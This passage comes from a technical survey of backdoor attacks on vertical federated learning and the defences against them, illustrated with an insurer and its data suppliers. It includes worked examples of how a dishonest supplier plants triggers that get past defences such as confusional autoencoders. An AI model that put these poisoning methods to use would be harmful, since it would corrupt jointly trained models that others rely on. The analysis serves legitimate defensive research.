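Suppose ordinary low-risk customers have an average provider embedding of (0.2, 0.6, −0.3, 0.8) and the suspect group has an average of (0.7, 1.1, −0.8, 0.3). The difference, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), is the provider's additive trigger. Subtracting the averages removes whatever makes an embedding typical of low risk, because it is present in both. UBD should therefore be less likely than Neural Cleanse to mistake a natural shortcut for a trigger.

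A little contamination of the validation data also has little effect on the estimate. If 5% of the low-risk validation samples contained the trigger, their average would shift by 5% of the trigger, and the estimated trigger would be only 5% too small. Mistakes in the grouping cause larger errors. If only half of the suspect group is poisoned, the estimate contains half of the trigger, mixed with any natural difference between the groups.

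### Retraining the top model

The insurer then uses the estimated trigger to repair the top model and leaves the suppliers' bottom models unchanged. Chen and colleagues call this step linear probing. Write H for a validation sample's joined embeddings, δ̂ for the estimated trigger, y for the true class and S for the suspected target class. The insurer minimises

L(H) + 0.1·L_f + L_m + R

L_f = −log(1 − p_S)

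L_m = −log p_y − log(1 − p_q)

The term L(H) is the ordinary loss on the clean sample. In the next two terms, p_S, p_y and p_q are the probabilities the model gives to the target class, the true class and the most likely wrong class after the insurer adds δ̂ to H.

Suppose a high-risk customer's embedding with the estimated trigger gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06 for low, medium and high risk. Then L_f is 2.3 and L_m is 5.1. If retraining changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, the losses fall to 0.05 and 0.27. Because L_m has a large weight, the model has to learn the right answer as well as avoid "low risk".

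The last term, R, concerns batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales values using their mean and variance. The network stores running averages of both during training. R penalises the retrained model if its means and variances move far from the stored averages, which should preserve what the model learned from the full dataset.

This kind of repair depends on how closely the estimated trigger resembles the real one. In FLIP, a defence for horizontal federated learning, trusted participants reconstruct a trigger and train on correctly labelled samples that contain it. Li and colleagues warn that FLIP may not work if the attacker's trigger is very different from the reconstructed one.

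### What Chen and colleagues found

Chen and colleagues tested UBD in a two-party setting against VILLAIN and the gradient-replacement attack, in which the attacker swaps embeddings to obtain the gradient it wants. They averaged each result over five runs.

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success rate without and with UBD | Clean accuracy without and with UBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient replacement | 94.1% and 1.7% | 73.5% and 76.5% |
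| CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 99.8% and 1.4% | 82.5% and 82.5% |
| NUS-WIDE | Gradient replacement | 95.9% and 4.9% | 87.1% and 84.2% |
| NUS-WIDE | VILLAIN | 100.0% and 2.2% | 85.8% and 85.6% |
| CINIC-10 | Gradient replacement | 88.2% and 10.8% | 61.1% and 65.6% |
| CINIC-10 | VILLAIN | 99.9% and 5.7% | 75.2% and 71.7% |
| ImageNette | Gradient replacement | 93.9% and 0.0% | 59.7% and 61.4% |
| ImageNette | VILLAIN | 100.0% and 0.0% | 73.2% and 72.2% |

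These results are much better than BTI-DBF's, and the largest loss of accuracy is 3.5 percentage points. UBD also worked on CINIC-10 when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the samples, although its results against VILLAIN then varied more between runs. Zhao and colleagues later retested UBD in BVBench.

The reconstructed trigger may not be the main reason the repair works. On CINIC-10, the suspect group contained on average 53% of VILLAIN's poisoned samples and 44% of the honest ones, which is close to a random split. The estimated trigger must often have been poor, yet retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 99.9% to 5.7%. Success rates after retraining were highest on CINIC-10, where the grouping was worst, so a good estimate probably helps. But retraining on clean data may remove much of the backdoor by itself. Chen and colleagues found that the repair was much less effective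 without the batch-normalisation term, but they did not report a similar comparison without the estimated trigger, which would show how much the reconstruction contributes.

The rule that the smaller group is the poisoned one may also fail. Chen and colleagues poisoned 5% of the samples for VILLAIN. If this is a share of the whole training set, as in Bai and colleagues' definition, it equals half of one class in a balanced ten-class dataset. The honest group could then easily be the smaller one. Its average would nearly match that of the clean validation samples, so the estimated trigger would be close to zero.

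### When there is not exactly one target class

UBD always selects exactly one target class, because it picks the class with the highest success rate without comparing that rate with a threshold. This lets it work with two classes, which the index of Neural Cleanse cannot do. But it also selects a target class when every supplier is honest, and the insurer then retrains a model that has no backdoor. With a minimum success rate, the insurer could conclude that there is no backdoor, but it would have to choose that minimum without knowing how strong an attack to expect.

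If the wearable provider has planted one trigger for "low risk" and another for "medium risk", UBD estimates and removes only the one with the higher success rate. The insurer could run UBD again on the repaired model, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Replacement triggers may be harder for UBD to reconstruct than additive ones. Suppose an attacker like the one He and colleagues describe sends 1.2 times the average low-risk embedding for every poisoned customer. When the insurer subtracts the average low-risk embedding, only 0.2 times that average is left. Adding this remainder to a high-risk applicant's embedding barely changes it, while the real attack replaces the embedding entirely. UBD could then give "low risk" a low score and select another class as the target. Chen and colleagues did not test this attack. In the triggerless attack, the training embeddings contain no poisoned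 group, so UBD would select a class based on natural differences between honest customers.

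## Disguising the labels with a confusional autoencoder

The confusional autoencoder (CAE) is meant to prevent a backdoor by hiding the label information that a clean-label attacker needs, whereas filters and trigger searches look for a backdoor that the attacker may already have planted.

Liu, Zou and colleagues set three conditions for the disguised labels. They should usually differ from the real labels, the insurer should be able to convert them back to the real ones almost perfectly, and they should leave a supplier as confused as possible about the real classes. Swapping two classes would meet only the first two conditions. If the insurer renamed every dog "cat" and every cat "dog", a supplier that knew the real class of one dog could identify all the others by their shared label. The CAE therefore turns each label into a blend of several classes.

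### How the insurer trains the autoencoder

As before, t is the true label as a vector and y is the true class. The encoder turns t into a soft label s, which is a list of probabilities, and the decoder turns s into a reconstruction t̂. The insurer trains the two networks together to minimise

L = CE(t, t̂) − λ₁·CE(t, s) − λ₂·H(s)

CE(t, q) = −log q_y

H(s) = −Σⱼ sⱼ log sⱼ

The term CE(t, t̂) is small when the decoder recovers the true class. CE(t, s) is large when the soft label gives the true class little probability, and its minus sign makes training favour such labels. The entropy H(s) is zero for an ordinary label and highest when all classes have the same probability. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

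The goals of high entropy and accurate label recovery conflict. If every class had the soft label (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), entropy would be at its maximum, but the decoder could not tell the classes apart. The autoencoder must therefore be trained to produce soft labels that have high entropy but still differ between classes.

The insurer can train the autoencoder before it contacts the suppliers, because the training uses randomly generated labels instead of customer records. Each of the two networks has a single hidden layer, which has 324 units when there are three classes. The suppliers then follow the usual training procedure and do not need to know about the disguise.

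### From a label to a prediction

Suppose the trained encoder produces these soft labels. The numbers are invented.

| True class | Probability of "low" | Probability of "medium" | Probability of "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Medium | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Each has an entropy of 0.93, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

Anna is low risk, and early in training the joint model gives her probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. In AggVFL, where the insurer only adds up the parties' outputs, the gradient for an ordinary label is p − t, or (−0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The negative entry reveals that she is low risk. With a soft label, the same derivation gives

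∂L/∂z = p − s = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) − (0.10, 0.55, 0.35) = (0.40, −0.35, −0.05)

Two entries are now negative, and neither is at "low". A provider that picked the most negative one would conclude that Anna is medium risk.

As training continues, the model learns to predict the soft labels. For a new low-risk applicant, it might return (0.14, 0.50, 0.36). The largest value, 0.50, would normally mean "medium", but the insurer passes the output through the decoder. A simple decoder would choose the nearest soft label, and the trained network should learn something similar. The output is 0.06 from the soft label for low risk, 0.49 from the one for medium and 0.51 from the one for high, so the insurer gets the correct answer, "low".

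### Rounding the gradients as well

Liu, Zou and colleagues also combined the CAE with DiscreteSGD, a method that rounds gradients. Liu, Kang and colleagues call the combination DCAE. According to *KDk*, the active party takes the range within two standard deviations of the mean of the first epoch's gradients, divides it into equal intervals, and rounds every later gradient value to the nearest endpoint. If the endpoints were 0.2 apart, Anna's disguised gradient would become (0.4, −0.4, 0.0).

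Rounding alone does little against an attacker that reads signs, because it preserves most of them. But it removes fine detail that a bottom model could use to learn about the classes. The CAE hides the signs, so the two methods remove different information.

### What the label inference tests found

The original tests on CIFAR-10 compared both versions with random noise and with gradient sparsification, which here sent only the largest tenth of the gradient values. In each cell, the first figure is the share of labels the attacker inferred correctly, and the second is the accuracy of the joint model. The CAE and DCAE figures are for an entropy weight λ₂ of 1.

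| Attack | No defence | Noise | Sparsification | CAE | DCAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct label inference | 100%, 83.1% | 49.1%, 83.2% | 0.6%, 10.0% | 0.0%, 80.5% | 0.0%, 79.5% |
| Gradient inversion | 89.3%, 81.5% | 14.4%, 46.9% | 87.4%, 18.2% | 24.7%, 80.3% | 6.0%, 72.5% |
| Passive model completion | 69.8%, 81.1% | 30.6%, 51.7% | 37.0%, 54.3% | 64.2%, 79.7% | 28.0%, 73.7% |
| Active model completion | 74.1%, 80.8% | 53.1%, 61.8% | 53.7%, 57.4% | 72.1%, 80.0% | 55.0%, 67.4% |

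The CAE lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points in every test and worked well against the two attacks that use gradients directly. Noise and sparsification usually lowered the joint model's accuracy much more. With sparsification, it fell as low as 10%, the same as random guessing.

An attacker with zero accuracy still learns something about the labels. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so an attacker that is never right has learned one class that each sample does not belong to. This matters most with two classes. If the CAE made a fraud detection model's labels look reversed and the attacker inferred only 10% of them correctly, it could get 90% right by reversing every guess. Liu, Zou and colleagues also ran two-class tests and counted low attack accuracy as a success.

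The CAE barely affected model completion, in which the attacker trains a classifier on its own embeddings. The attacker had 40 labelled samples, so it could learn directly which embeddings matched each real class. Liu, Kang and colleagues later listed model completion among the attacks that the CAE defends against, but these results do not support that. DCAE, however, reduced the accuracy of passive model completion to 28%. With an entropy weight of 0.5, the attack's accuracy was 32%, and the joint model was 79% accurate instead of 74%.

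It is unclear how the entropy weight affects label inference. Liu, Zou and colleagues write that more confusion makes the labels easier to recover, because the soft label then gives the true class more probability. In their CIFAR-10 results, however, the accuracy of gradient inversion fell from 29.7% to 24.7% as the weight rose from zero to one.

### Tests against gradient replacement

In the gradient-replacement attack, the provider swaps embeddings to train on Ben's triggered data with the gradient for Anna, who is low risk. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested the CAE against this attack on MNIST, five classes of NUS-WIDE and 20 classes of CIFAR-100. The trigger in the images was a four-pixel pattern, which they added to about 1% of the training samples.

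The CAE reduced the attack's success about as much as noise did, but the joint model stayed much more accurate. Sparsification damaged the model and left the backdoor working. The results were similar when three passive parties attacked together, each with a one-pixel trigger, although this attack was much stronger without a defence.

These results depended on the entropy term. Without it, the encoder mainly switches labels between classes. The attack still succeeded in that case because Anna's gradient trains the provider's bottom model to produce whatever output the decoder turns into "low risk".

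It is less obvious why a blended label should stop the attack, since Anna's gradient still leads towards a blend that decodes to "low risk". One possible reason is that a blend is harder to match. With an ordinary label, the provider can push the output for "low" as high as it likes, and the attack in these tests multiplied the borrowed gradient by ten. But a blended label requires all the outputs to end up in roughly the right proportions, even after the insurer adds the honest party's outputs for a high-risk applicant. The CAE's success here may therefore depend on how crudely the attacker trains its bottom model.

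### How a trigger survives the disguise

The objection to swapping cats and dogs also applies to blended labels. The encoder has no random component, so every low-risk customer receives the same soft label, (0.10, 0.55, 0.35). An attacker that knows that some customers are low-risk can connect its trigger to that soft label without seeing its values.

In the earlier example of a top model with a single linear layer, each poisoned sample changed the weights for "low risk" by η(1 − p)h. With soft labels, the weights wⱼ for every output j change by

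Δwⱼ = η(sⱼ − pⱼ)h

where η is again the learning rate and h the provider's embedding. Suppose the provider adds a trigger E to the embeddings of a few customers it knows to be low risk. If the model currently gives one of them the probabilities (0.30, 0.35, 0.35), then s − p is (−0.20, 0.20, 0.00). The step teaches the model to lower its first output and raise its second when it receives E. Over many steps, the trigger becomes a signal for the whole blend.

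The provider later adds E to a high-risk applicant's embedding. Without the trigger, the output might be (0.54, 0.35, 0.11), which the insurer's decoder turns into "high". With the trigger, it might be (0.13, 0.52, 0.35), which the decoder turns into "low", so the attack succeeds.

The defence relies on the false assumption that a supplier can tell which of its samples belong to the target class only by reading the gradients. Liu, Zou and colleagues exclude attackers with enough labelled examples to connect their own data with the real classes, but a backdoor attacker needs even less. It needs only a few customers it knows are in the target class, and it does not need to know the soft labels, the decoder or anything about the other classes.

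Giving each low-risk customer a different random blend would not solve the problem. Each blend would still have to decode to "low risk", so the trigger would still appear only with blends that mean "low risk". Any disguise that the insurer can reverse keeps the members of a class grouped in this way, so it can make them harder to find but cannot stop the top model from learning what they have in common.

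DCAE has the same limit. The insurer rounds the gradients it sends to suppliers but can train its own top model with the exact ones, so rounding does not prevent the top model from learning a trigger that the provider puts in the embedding. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested DCAE only against label inference, although Liu, Kang and colleagues describe it as promising against targeted backdoors.

How much the CAE hinders an attacker with only one known sample depends on how the attacker finds more. VILLAIN's embedding swap tests only whether two customers have the same label, so it still works when the labels are disguised. The signal is weaker, because the soft labels in the example are 0.55 apart, compared with 1.41 for ordinary labels. The attack in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* infers labels without information from the server, so disguised gradients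 should not affect that step.

### Tests with attackers that know some labels

According to Hu and colleagues, He and colleagues showed that the CAE can fail against an attacker who has obtained the labels of a few samples outside the training process. Hu and colleagues then tested the CAE against four attackers that had enough label information to plant a trigger. The first table gives the ASR without and with the CAE.

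| Dataset | VILLAIN | He and colleagues | Naseri and colleagues | Partial replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 99.5% and 0.0% | 100.0% and 98.9% | 77.8% and 58.2% | 100.0% and 100.0% |
| Credit | 69.0% and 0.0% | 100.0% and 0.0% | 42.0% and 24.0% | 100.0% and 0.0% |
| MNIST | 100.0% and 61.5% | 66.3% and 0.0% | 45.9% and 19.7% | 100.0% and 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% and 81.1% | 94.0% and 6.2% | 73.1% and 59.0% | 88.7% and 83.3% |
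| CINIC-10 | 93.6% and 1.3% | 93.7% and 31.5% | 93.6% and 0.4% | 92.9% and 0.3% |

The second gives clean accuracy in the same tests.

| Dataset | VILLAIN | He and colleagues | Naseri and colleagues | Partial replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 89.8% and 88.1% | 89.8% and 89.5% | 89.7% and 89.9% | 88.1% and 88.1% |
| Credit | 71.0% and 76.0% | 79.0% and 69.0% | 75.0% and 76.0% | 76.0% and 76.0% |
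| MNIST | 99.1% and 77.7% | 99.1% and 32.7% | 99.2% and 88.3% | 99.2% and 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.3% and 63.9% | 72.6% and 41.6% | 71.9% and 70.5% | 72.4% and 61.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 58.1% and 41.2% | 57.8% and 38.0% | 58.1% and 34.0% | 57.2% and 41.7% |

The defence failed most clearly where the model stayed accurate. On Bank, the attack by He and colleagues kept an ASR of 98.9% while accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Naseri and colleagues still succeeded 59% of the time, and the model lost only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. In both cases, the decoder must have worked well for ordinary samples, and it apparently worked for triggered ones too.

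In most cases where the CAE appeared to work, the model's accuracy also fell sharply. In the image tests, whenever the CAE reduced the ASR below 10%, clean accuracy fell by at least 15 points. VILLAIN's ASR on CINIC-10 fell from 93.6% to 1.3%, but the model lost nearly a third of its accuracy. This result still scores 85 out of 100 on the summary measure that Hu and colleagues use.

The results on the two financial tables need caution. The zero for VILLAIN on Bank comes with an accuracy of 88.1%, the same as that of a model that always answers "no". Credit contains only 1,000 customers, and its figures are all whole percentages, so small differences there mean little.

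Hu and colleagues also tested a defence that sends suppliers fake gradients. Against partial replacement on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 88.7% to 98.8% and accuracy fell from 72.4% to 38.1%. Once the attacker knows where to put its trigger, it can plant the backdoor without useful gradients.

Disguised labels are even less relevant to the triggerless attack. The top model has learned to turn typical low-risk embeddings into the soft label for low risk. If the provider sends such an embedding for a different person, the top model outputs that soft label and the decoder converts it back to "low risk". Liu, Lou and colleagues tested this with an attacker that knew one labelled sample per class.

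| Dataset | Success rate without the CAE | Success rate with the CAE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 84.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 88.6% |

Variation between runs might explain even the drops on the two simpler datasets. Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that all the parties are still training a good model, so the attacker's bottom model still learns to separate the classes. They suggest that harder datasets need more complex bottom models, which contribute more to the prediction and are less sensitive to the CAE.

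### Why the results vary so much

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy without a defence was between 71.9% and 72.6% under all four attacks. With the CAE, it ranged from 41.6% to 70.5%. The attacks alone cannot easily explain this 29-point range, since they hardly changed accuracy without a defence. Some of the variation probably comes from the CAE itself, even though each figure is an average of five runs.

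One likely source is the decoder. The insurer trains it only on the exact soft labels, which means ten different inputs for a ten-class task. In use, it receives the joint model's predictions, and these fall between the soft labels whenever the model is unsure. Suppose that training had produced a less convenient set of blends:

| True class | Soft label |
|---|---|
| Low | (0.10, 0.50, 0.40) |
| Medium | (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) |
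| High | (0.36, 0.36, 0.28) |

If the model gives an applicant equal probabilities of low and medium risk and zero probability of high risk, it predicts the average of the blends for low and medium, (0.30, 0.30, 0.40). This is 0.28 away from each of them but only 0.15 from the blend for high risk, so a decoder that chose the nearest blend would output "high". With ordinary labels, the prediction would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the insurer would choose either "low" or "medium".

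A decoder might even stop producing some classes. MNIST is an easy task, so it is surprising that accuracy there fell from 99% to between 33% and 88%. A nearly perfect model whose decoder never output two of the ten digits would score about 79%, close to the results under VILLAIN and partial replacement.

This could also explain the very low ASRs on CINIC-10. A model with 41% accuracy that spread its errors evenly would assign about 6.5% of the images from other classes to the target class, but the measured ASR was 1.3% or less under three of the four attacks. If the decoder rarely output the target class, the trigger would seem to fail even if the top model had learned it. Hu and colleagues did not report per-class accuracy, which would test this explanation.

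The tests also used different model designs. Liu, Zou and colleagues mostly tested AggVFL, where a fixed sum produces the output. Hu and colleagues' image tests used a four-layer top model, which can learn a trigger in the embedding. The entropy weight also matters, because even gradient replacement succeeds when entropy is too low, and the blends become hard to distinguish when it is too high.

### Replacing labels with a teacher's guesses

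*KDk* (2024) also uses soft labels but needs no decoder. The active party trains a separate teacher network to estimate each sample's class probabilities, then keeps the k most likely classes. The top class receives a probability of 1 − ε, the other k − 1 share ε equally, and all remaining classes receive zero.

The method hides the label only some of the time. If the teacher ranks low risk as most likely for Anna and medium as next most likely, her label with k = 2 and ε = 0.45 is (0.55, 0.45, 0). With the earlier prediction of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the gradient is (−0.05, −0.25, 0.30), and the attacker would wrongly guess "medium". If the prediction had been (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the gradient would be (−0.25, −0.15, 0.40), and the attacker would correctly guess "low".

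On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of direct label inference from 100% to 38.5% and of passive model completion from 80.6% to 43.9%. The joint model's accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. Its result against model completion is much better than the CAE's, but the two papers used different settings.

Because the true class normally keeps the highest probability, the insurer can read predictions directly. This works only if 1 − ε is greater than ε/(k − 1), so with k = 5, ε must stay below 0.8. When the researchers set ε to 0.85, the true class received 0.15 and each of the other four received 0.21, and accuracy fell to 37.5%.

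The method suits tasks with many classes. With ten classes and k = 10, it was largely ineffective, because every wrong class then had the same probability and the gradients again resembled those for ordinary labels. An insurer with three risk classes would face the same problem at k = 3, so only k = 2 would be useful. On Criteo, which has two classes, direct inference was still right 80% of the time.

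The researchers tested KDk only against label inference. An attacker that already knew some low-risk customers could probably still plant a backdoor, since "low" would usually have the highest probability in those customers' labels. The soft labels might limit the backdoor's strength. In the linear example, the effect of each poisoned sample would be proportional to 0.55 − p instead of 1 − p, so a sample would stop strengthening the trigger once the model gave that customer a 0.55 probability of "low". Only a test with a backdoor could show whether this matters in practice.

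### Giving the top model more of the layers

Liu, Xu and colleagues propose moving layers from the bottom models to the top model, which protects labels without disguising them. On CINIC-10, moving three layers reduced the accuracy of model completion from 53% to 26%, and that of clustering from 44% to 14%. The effect was smaller on easier data such as MNIST, where the accuracy of model completion fell only from 96% to 94%. The joint model's accuracy barely changed on either dataset. Moving layers also made the CAE and four other defences more effective against label inference.

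Moving layers out of a supplier's bottom model weakens privacy. The shorter model processes the raw data less, so its embeddings may reveal more about each customer's activity or medical history. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore advise against moving too many layers.

The paper does not test the method against backdoors. It argues that attackers who find labels harder to infer will also find targeted backdoors harder to plant. This is reasonable for attackers that rely on inference, but it does not apply to a provider that can already identify enough low-risk customers from its own records. The top model would still learn from those customers' correct labels, and it would have more layers to use in recognising a trigger.

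A dishonest provider might also undo the change, because the insurer cannot inspect the provider's bottom model. In a triggerless attack, Liu, Lou and colleagues let the attacker add three layers to its bottom model while the honest parties kept theirs unchanged. The attack's success rate rose from 85% to almost 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 98% on CINIC-10.

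## What happens when attacks and defences are tested under the same conditions

Most of the results so far come from papers that each chose their own networks, data and attacker. VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10, for example, was 98.7% in its own paper, 91% in the tests of FILTER and 76% in the tests of SecureSplit. Zhao and colleagues built BVBench, published in August 2026, to run nine attacks and eight defences in one system, and VILLAIN's success rate there was 9.99%.

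### One system for all the methods

The attack papers used very different set-ups, with top models of one to four layers, five kinds of bottom model and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. More than half of the groups published no official code, so Zhao and colleagues had to rewrite some methods from scratch.

In BVBench, every model trains for 50 epochs with the same optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001, and every top model has two layers. For each attack and defence, BVBench mostly keeps the settings from the original paper. If a paper used different settings for different datasets, BVBench applies the CIFAR-10 settings to all of them. If a paper left a setting out, Zhao and colleagues searched for the best value on CIFAR-10. They argue that a real active party could not tune its system for each new task.

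| Dataset | Content | Parties | Classes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs cut into pieces | 2 | 10 | 60,000 |
| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | Motion-sensor readings of human activities | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and tabular data | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUS-WIDE | Numerical features of tagged photographs | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |

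Zhao and colleagues include CIFAR-10 only to check their versions of the methods against published results. The other five datasets have natural divisions between the parties.

### Why pictures cut in half mislead

The two halves of a photograph contain the same kind of data and are usually about equally informative. CIFAR-10 also has the same number of samples in every class. An insurer's partners hold different kinds of data, some more informative than others, and real classes are often unequal in size. PTB-XL, for example, includes both recordings over time and tables, so the parties need different bottom models, which produce embeddings of either 512 or 100 numbers. Researchers split photographs largely because they have few alternatives. *MARS-VFL* (2025), the benchmark from which BVBench takes KUHAR and PTB-XL, explains that few real datasets are public because of privacy concerns.

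How noticeable an attack is depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, eight of the nine attacks lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On KUHAR, five of them lowered it by more than 20 points, and VILLAIN lowered it from 62.9% to 12.4%. An insurer would notice a drop that large before the attacker used the backdoor.

### How BVBench measures success

BVBench's figures for clean accuracy and utility recovery are not shares of samples. They are macro-F1 scores, which give every class equal weight. For one class, precision is the share of samples assigned to the class that really belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's samples that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two:

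F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants are low risk, 10 are medium and 10 are high. A model that always answers "low" is right 80% of the time, but its F1 scores are 89%, 0% and 0%, so its macro-F1 is 30%. Macro-F1 would also have been low for the models that probably always answered "no" on the Bank data, which would have made the problem visible.

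BVBench also calculates the attack success rate (ASR) differently. For each true class, including the target class, it finds the share of triggered samples that the model assigns to the target class, then averages these shares. If the model ignores the trigger, a sample still counts as a success when the target is the class the model assigns it to. Averaged over every possible target, the ASR is then exactly 1/C for C classes, which is 5.6% on KUHAR but 50% on NUS-WIDE.

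High ASRs on data with few classes therefore overstate the trigger's effect. An ASR of 82% on NUS-WIDE means that the trigger changed the model's predictions for about 64% of samples from the other class, if the model still classified every target-class sample correctly. An average ASR of 1/C can also hide a trigger that has an effect. If a trigger always made the model predict "low", whichever class the attacker wanted, its ASR would be 100% when the target was "low" and zero for the other two targets, or 33.3% on average.

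### How the attacks did

The table gives each attack's ASR in percent. The first row shows what a model that ignored the trigger would score.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger ignored | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| He and colleagues | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
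| PMP | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| Xuan and colleagues | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| HijackVFL | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| LFBA | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| BAEVFL | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| Naseri and colleagues | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |
| VILLAIN | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |

Most of the attacks were inconsistent across datasets. Zhao and colleagues conclude that all of them were, but the replacement attack of He and colleagues succeeded at least 72% of the time on every dataset. Its main drawback was a fall in clean accuracy on Satellite, from 66.8% to 57.2%.

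That attack, LMP and PMP all start with several known samples of the target class and do not infer any labels, whereas the other six attacks have to. On KUHAR, the first three had success rates of 36% to 72%, while none of the other six exceeded 8%. Poor label inference is a likely reason for the gap. *HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) also identifies the low precision of label inference as a constraint on earlier attacks.

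VILLAIN's result is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues used a different kind of bottom model, a different optimiser and embeddings of 64 numbers, whereas BVBench's image embeddings have 512. Several other groups have made the attack work on CIFAR-10, including Chen and colleagues, who tuned its settings for the strongest attack and reached 99.8%. The BVBench result is good evidence that VILLAIN depends heavily on the set-up, but not that it fails in general. Zhao and colleagues say they contacted the original authors when a method did not match its published results, but do not report the outcome.

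Faulty code can also produce such gaps. *BackFed* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, reports errors in the official code of several attacks that inflated their results. Zhao and colleagues report no such errors in VILLAIN's code and attribute its lower figures to the shared test settings.

BVBench averages attack success over all classes, which puts the attack by Naseri and colleagues at a disadvantage because it works on only one source class. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect version would succeed on just that class and the target class itself, which counts automatically. Two classes out of ten give an ASR of about 20%, apart from the model's ordinary mistakes. Unless BVBench changed the attack's design, the measured 15.5% could come from an attack that partly works.

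### Majority classes, random seeds and the number of parties

Zhao and colleagues repeated each attack on Satellite with every class as the target. Almost all the attacks worked best when the target was the largest class. A large class gives the attacker more samples to poison, and a trigger that only disrupts the model's prediction may also shift it towards the most common class. A provider that wanted the model to output "low risk" would therefore find the attack easier if most customers were low risk.

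The difference grew when the attacker planted a backdoor to every class at once. The attack by He and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time for the largest class and never for the others.

Measured attack success also depends on chance. On the Vehicle dataset, the attack success rate of BAEVFL, an attack meant for encrypted systems, fell from 100% to zero between two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later. It also changed with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. A paper that reports only one run could therefore report 100% or zero, depending on the epoch at which training stopped.

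Zhao and colleagues ran Satellite with between two and 16 parties. As the number of parties rose, the attacker's share of the top model's input fell from 50% to about 6%, which strongly affected the attacks' success. Attacks that changed the embedding still did better than those that changed the attacker's data, whatever the number of parties.

### How the defences did

Zhao and colleagues tested eight defences. Four were designed for vertical federated learning: VFLIP, VFLMonitor, Universal Backdoor Defense (UBD) and general backdoor detection (GBD) by Yuan and colleagues. The other four are generic. Gradient noise adds random numbers to the gradients that suppliers receive, and gradient pruning normally removes the smallest gradient values. Embedding normalisation rescales embeddings to a common size. Embedding dropout randomly deletes parts of them so that the top model does not rely too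 much on any one part.

Each cell lists clean accuracy, ASR and utility recovery, in that order, as percentages averaged over all nine attacks and all target classes.

| Defence | KUHAR | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8, 20.5, 27.2 | 83.7, 73.7, 35.7 | 78.1, 82.8, 49.4 |
| VFLIP | 0.3, 6.2, 0.3 | 22.4, 33.6, 21.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 41.9 |
| VFLMonitor | 26.2, 7.1, 16.2 | 62.5, 29.0, 31.8 | 76.7, 60.1, 73.2 |
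| UBD | 50.6, 21.5, 28.5 | 83.1, 72.1, 31.6 | 76.9, 72.5, 59.0 |
| GBD | 60.0, 15.2, 26.0 | 81.1, 37.6, 32.1 | 74.0, 71.8, 47.9 |
| Gradient pruning | 58.9, 20.1, 27.3 | 84.7, 67.3, 39.7 | 78.7, 79.1, 53.2 |
| Gradient noise | 40.9, 15.7, 22.2 | 82.7, 57.2, 53.7 | 75.9, 54.4, 71.6 |
| Embedding normalisation | 57.5, 13.6, 37.2 | 84.7, 73.8, 42.5 | 76.7, 54.0, 68.3 |
| Embedding dropout | 27.0, 17.2, 17.9 | 84.6, 75.4, 42.0 | 78.7, 78.4, 54.8 |

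#### VFLIP

VFLIP reduces ASR to the level of an ignored trigger on all three datasets, but it does so by ruining the model. Its ASR on KUHAR is the best of any defence. On NUS-WIDE, clean accuracy and utility recovery are both 41.94%, and ASR is 50.00%. A model that always predicted the same class would produce these three figures if about 72% of the samples belonged to that class. The 0.3% on KUHAR would also fit a model that always predicts one fairly rare activity.

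In Cho and colleagues' tests, VFLIP had lowered accuracy by only about two points on a five-class version of NUS-WIDE. A badly trained masked autoencoder could explain the difference, because VFLIP passes every embedding through it before the top model makes a prediction. BVBench used VFLIP's CIFAR-10 settings throughout, whereas Cho and colleagues adjusted theirs and trained the autoencoder for 20 epochs on most datasets and 50 on ImageNette. An insurer would quickly see such a failure in the results for its own labelled customers, and could retrain the autoencoder or switch it off. BVBench's result is therefore strong evidence that VFLIP needs adjusting for each task, but weaker evidence about how well it works once adjusted.

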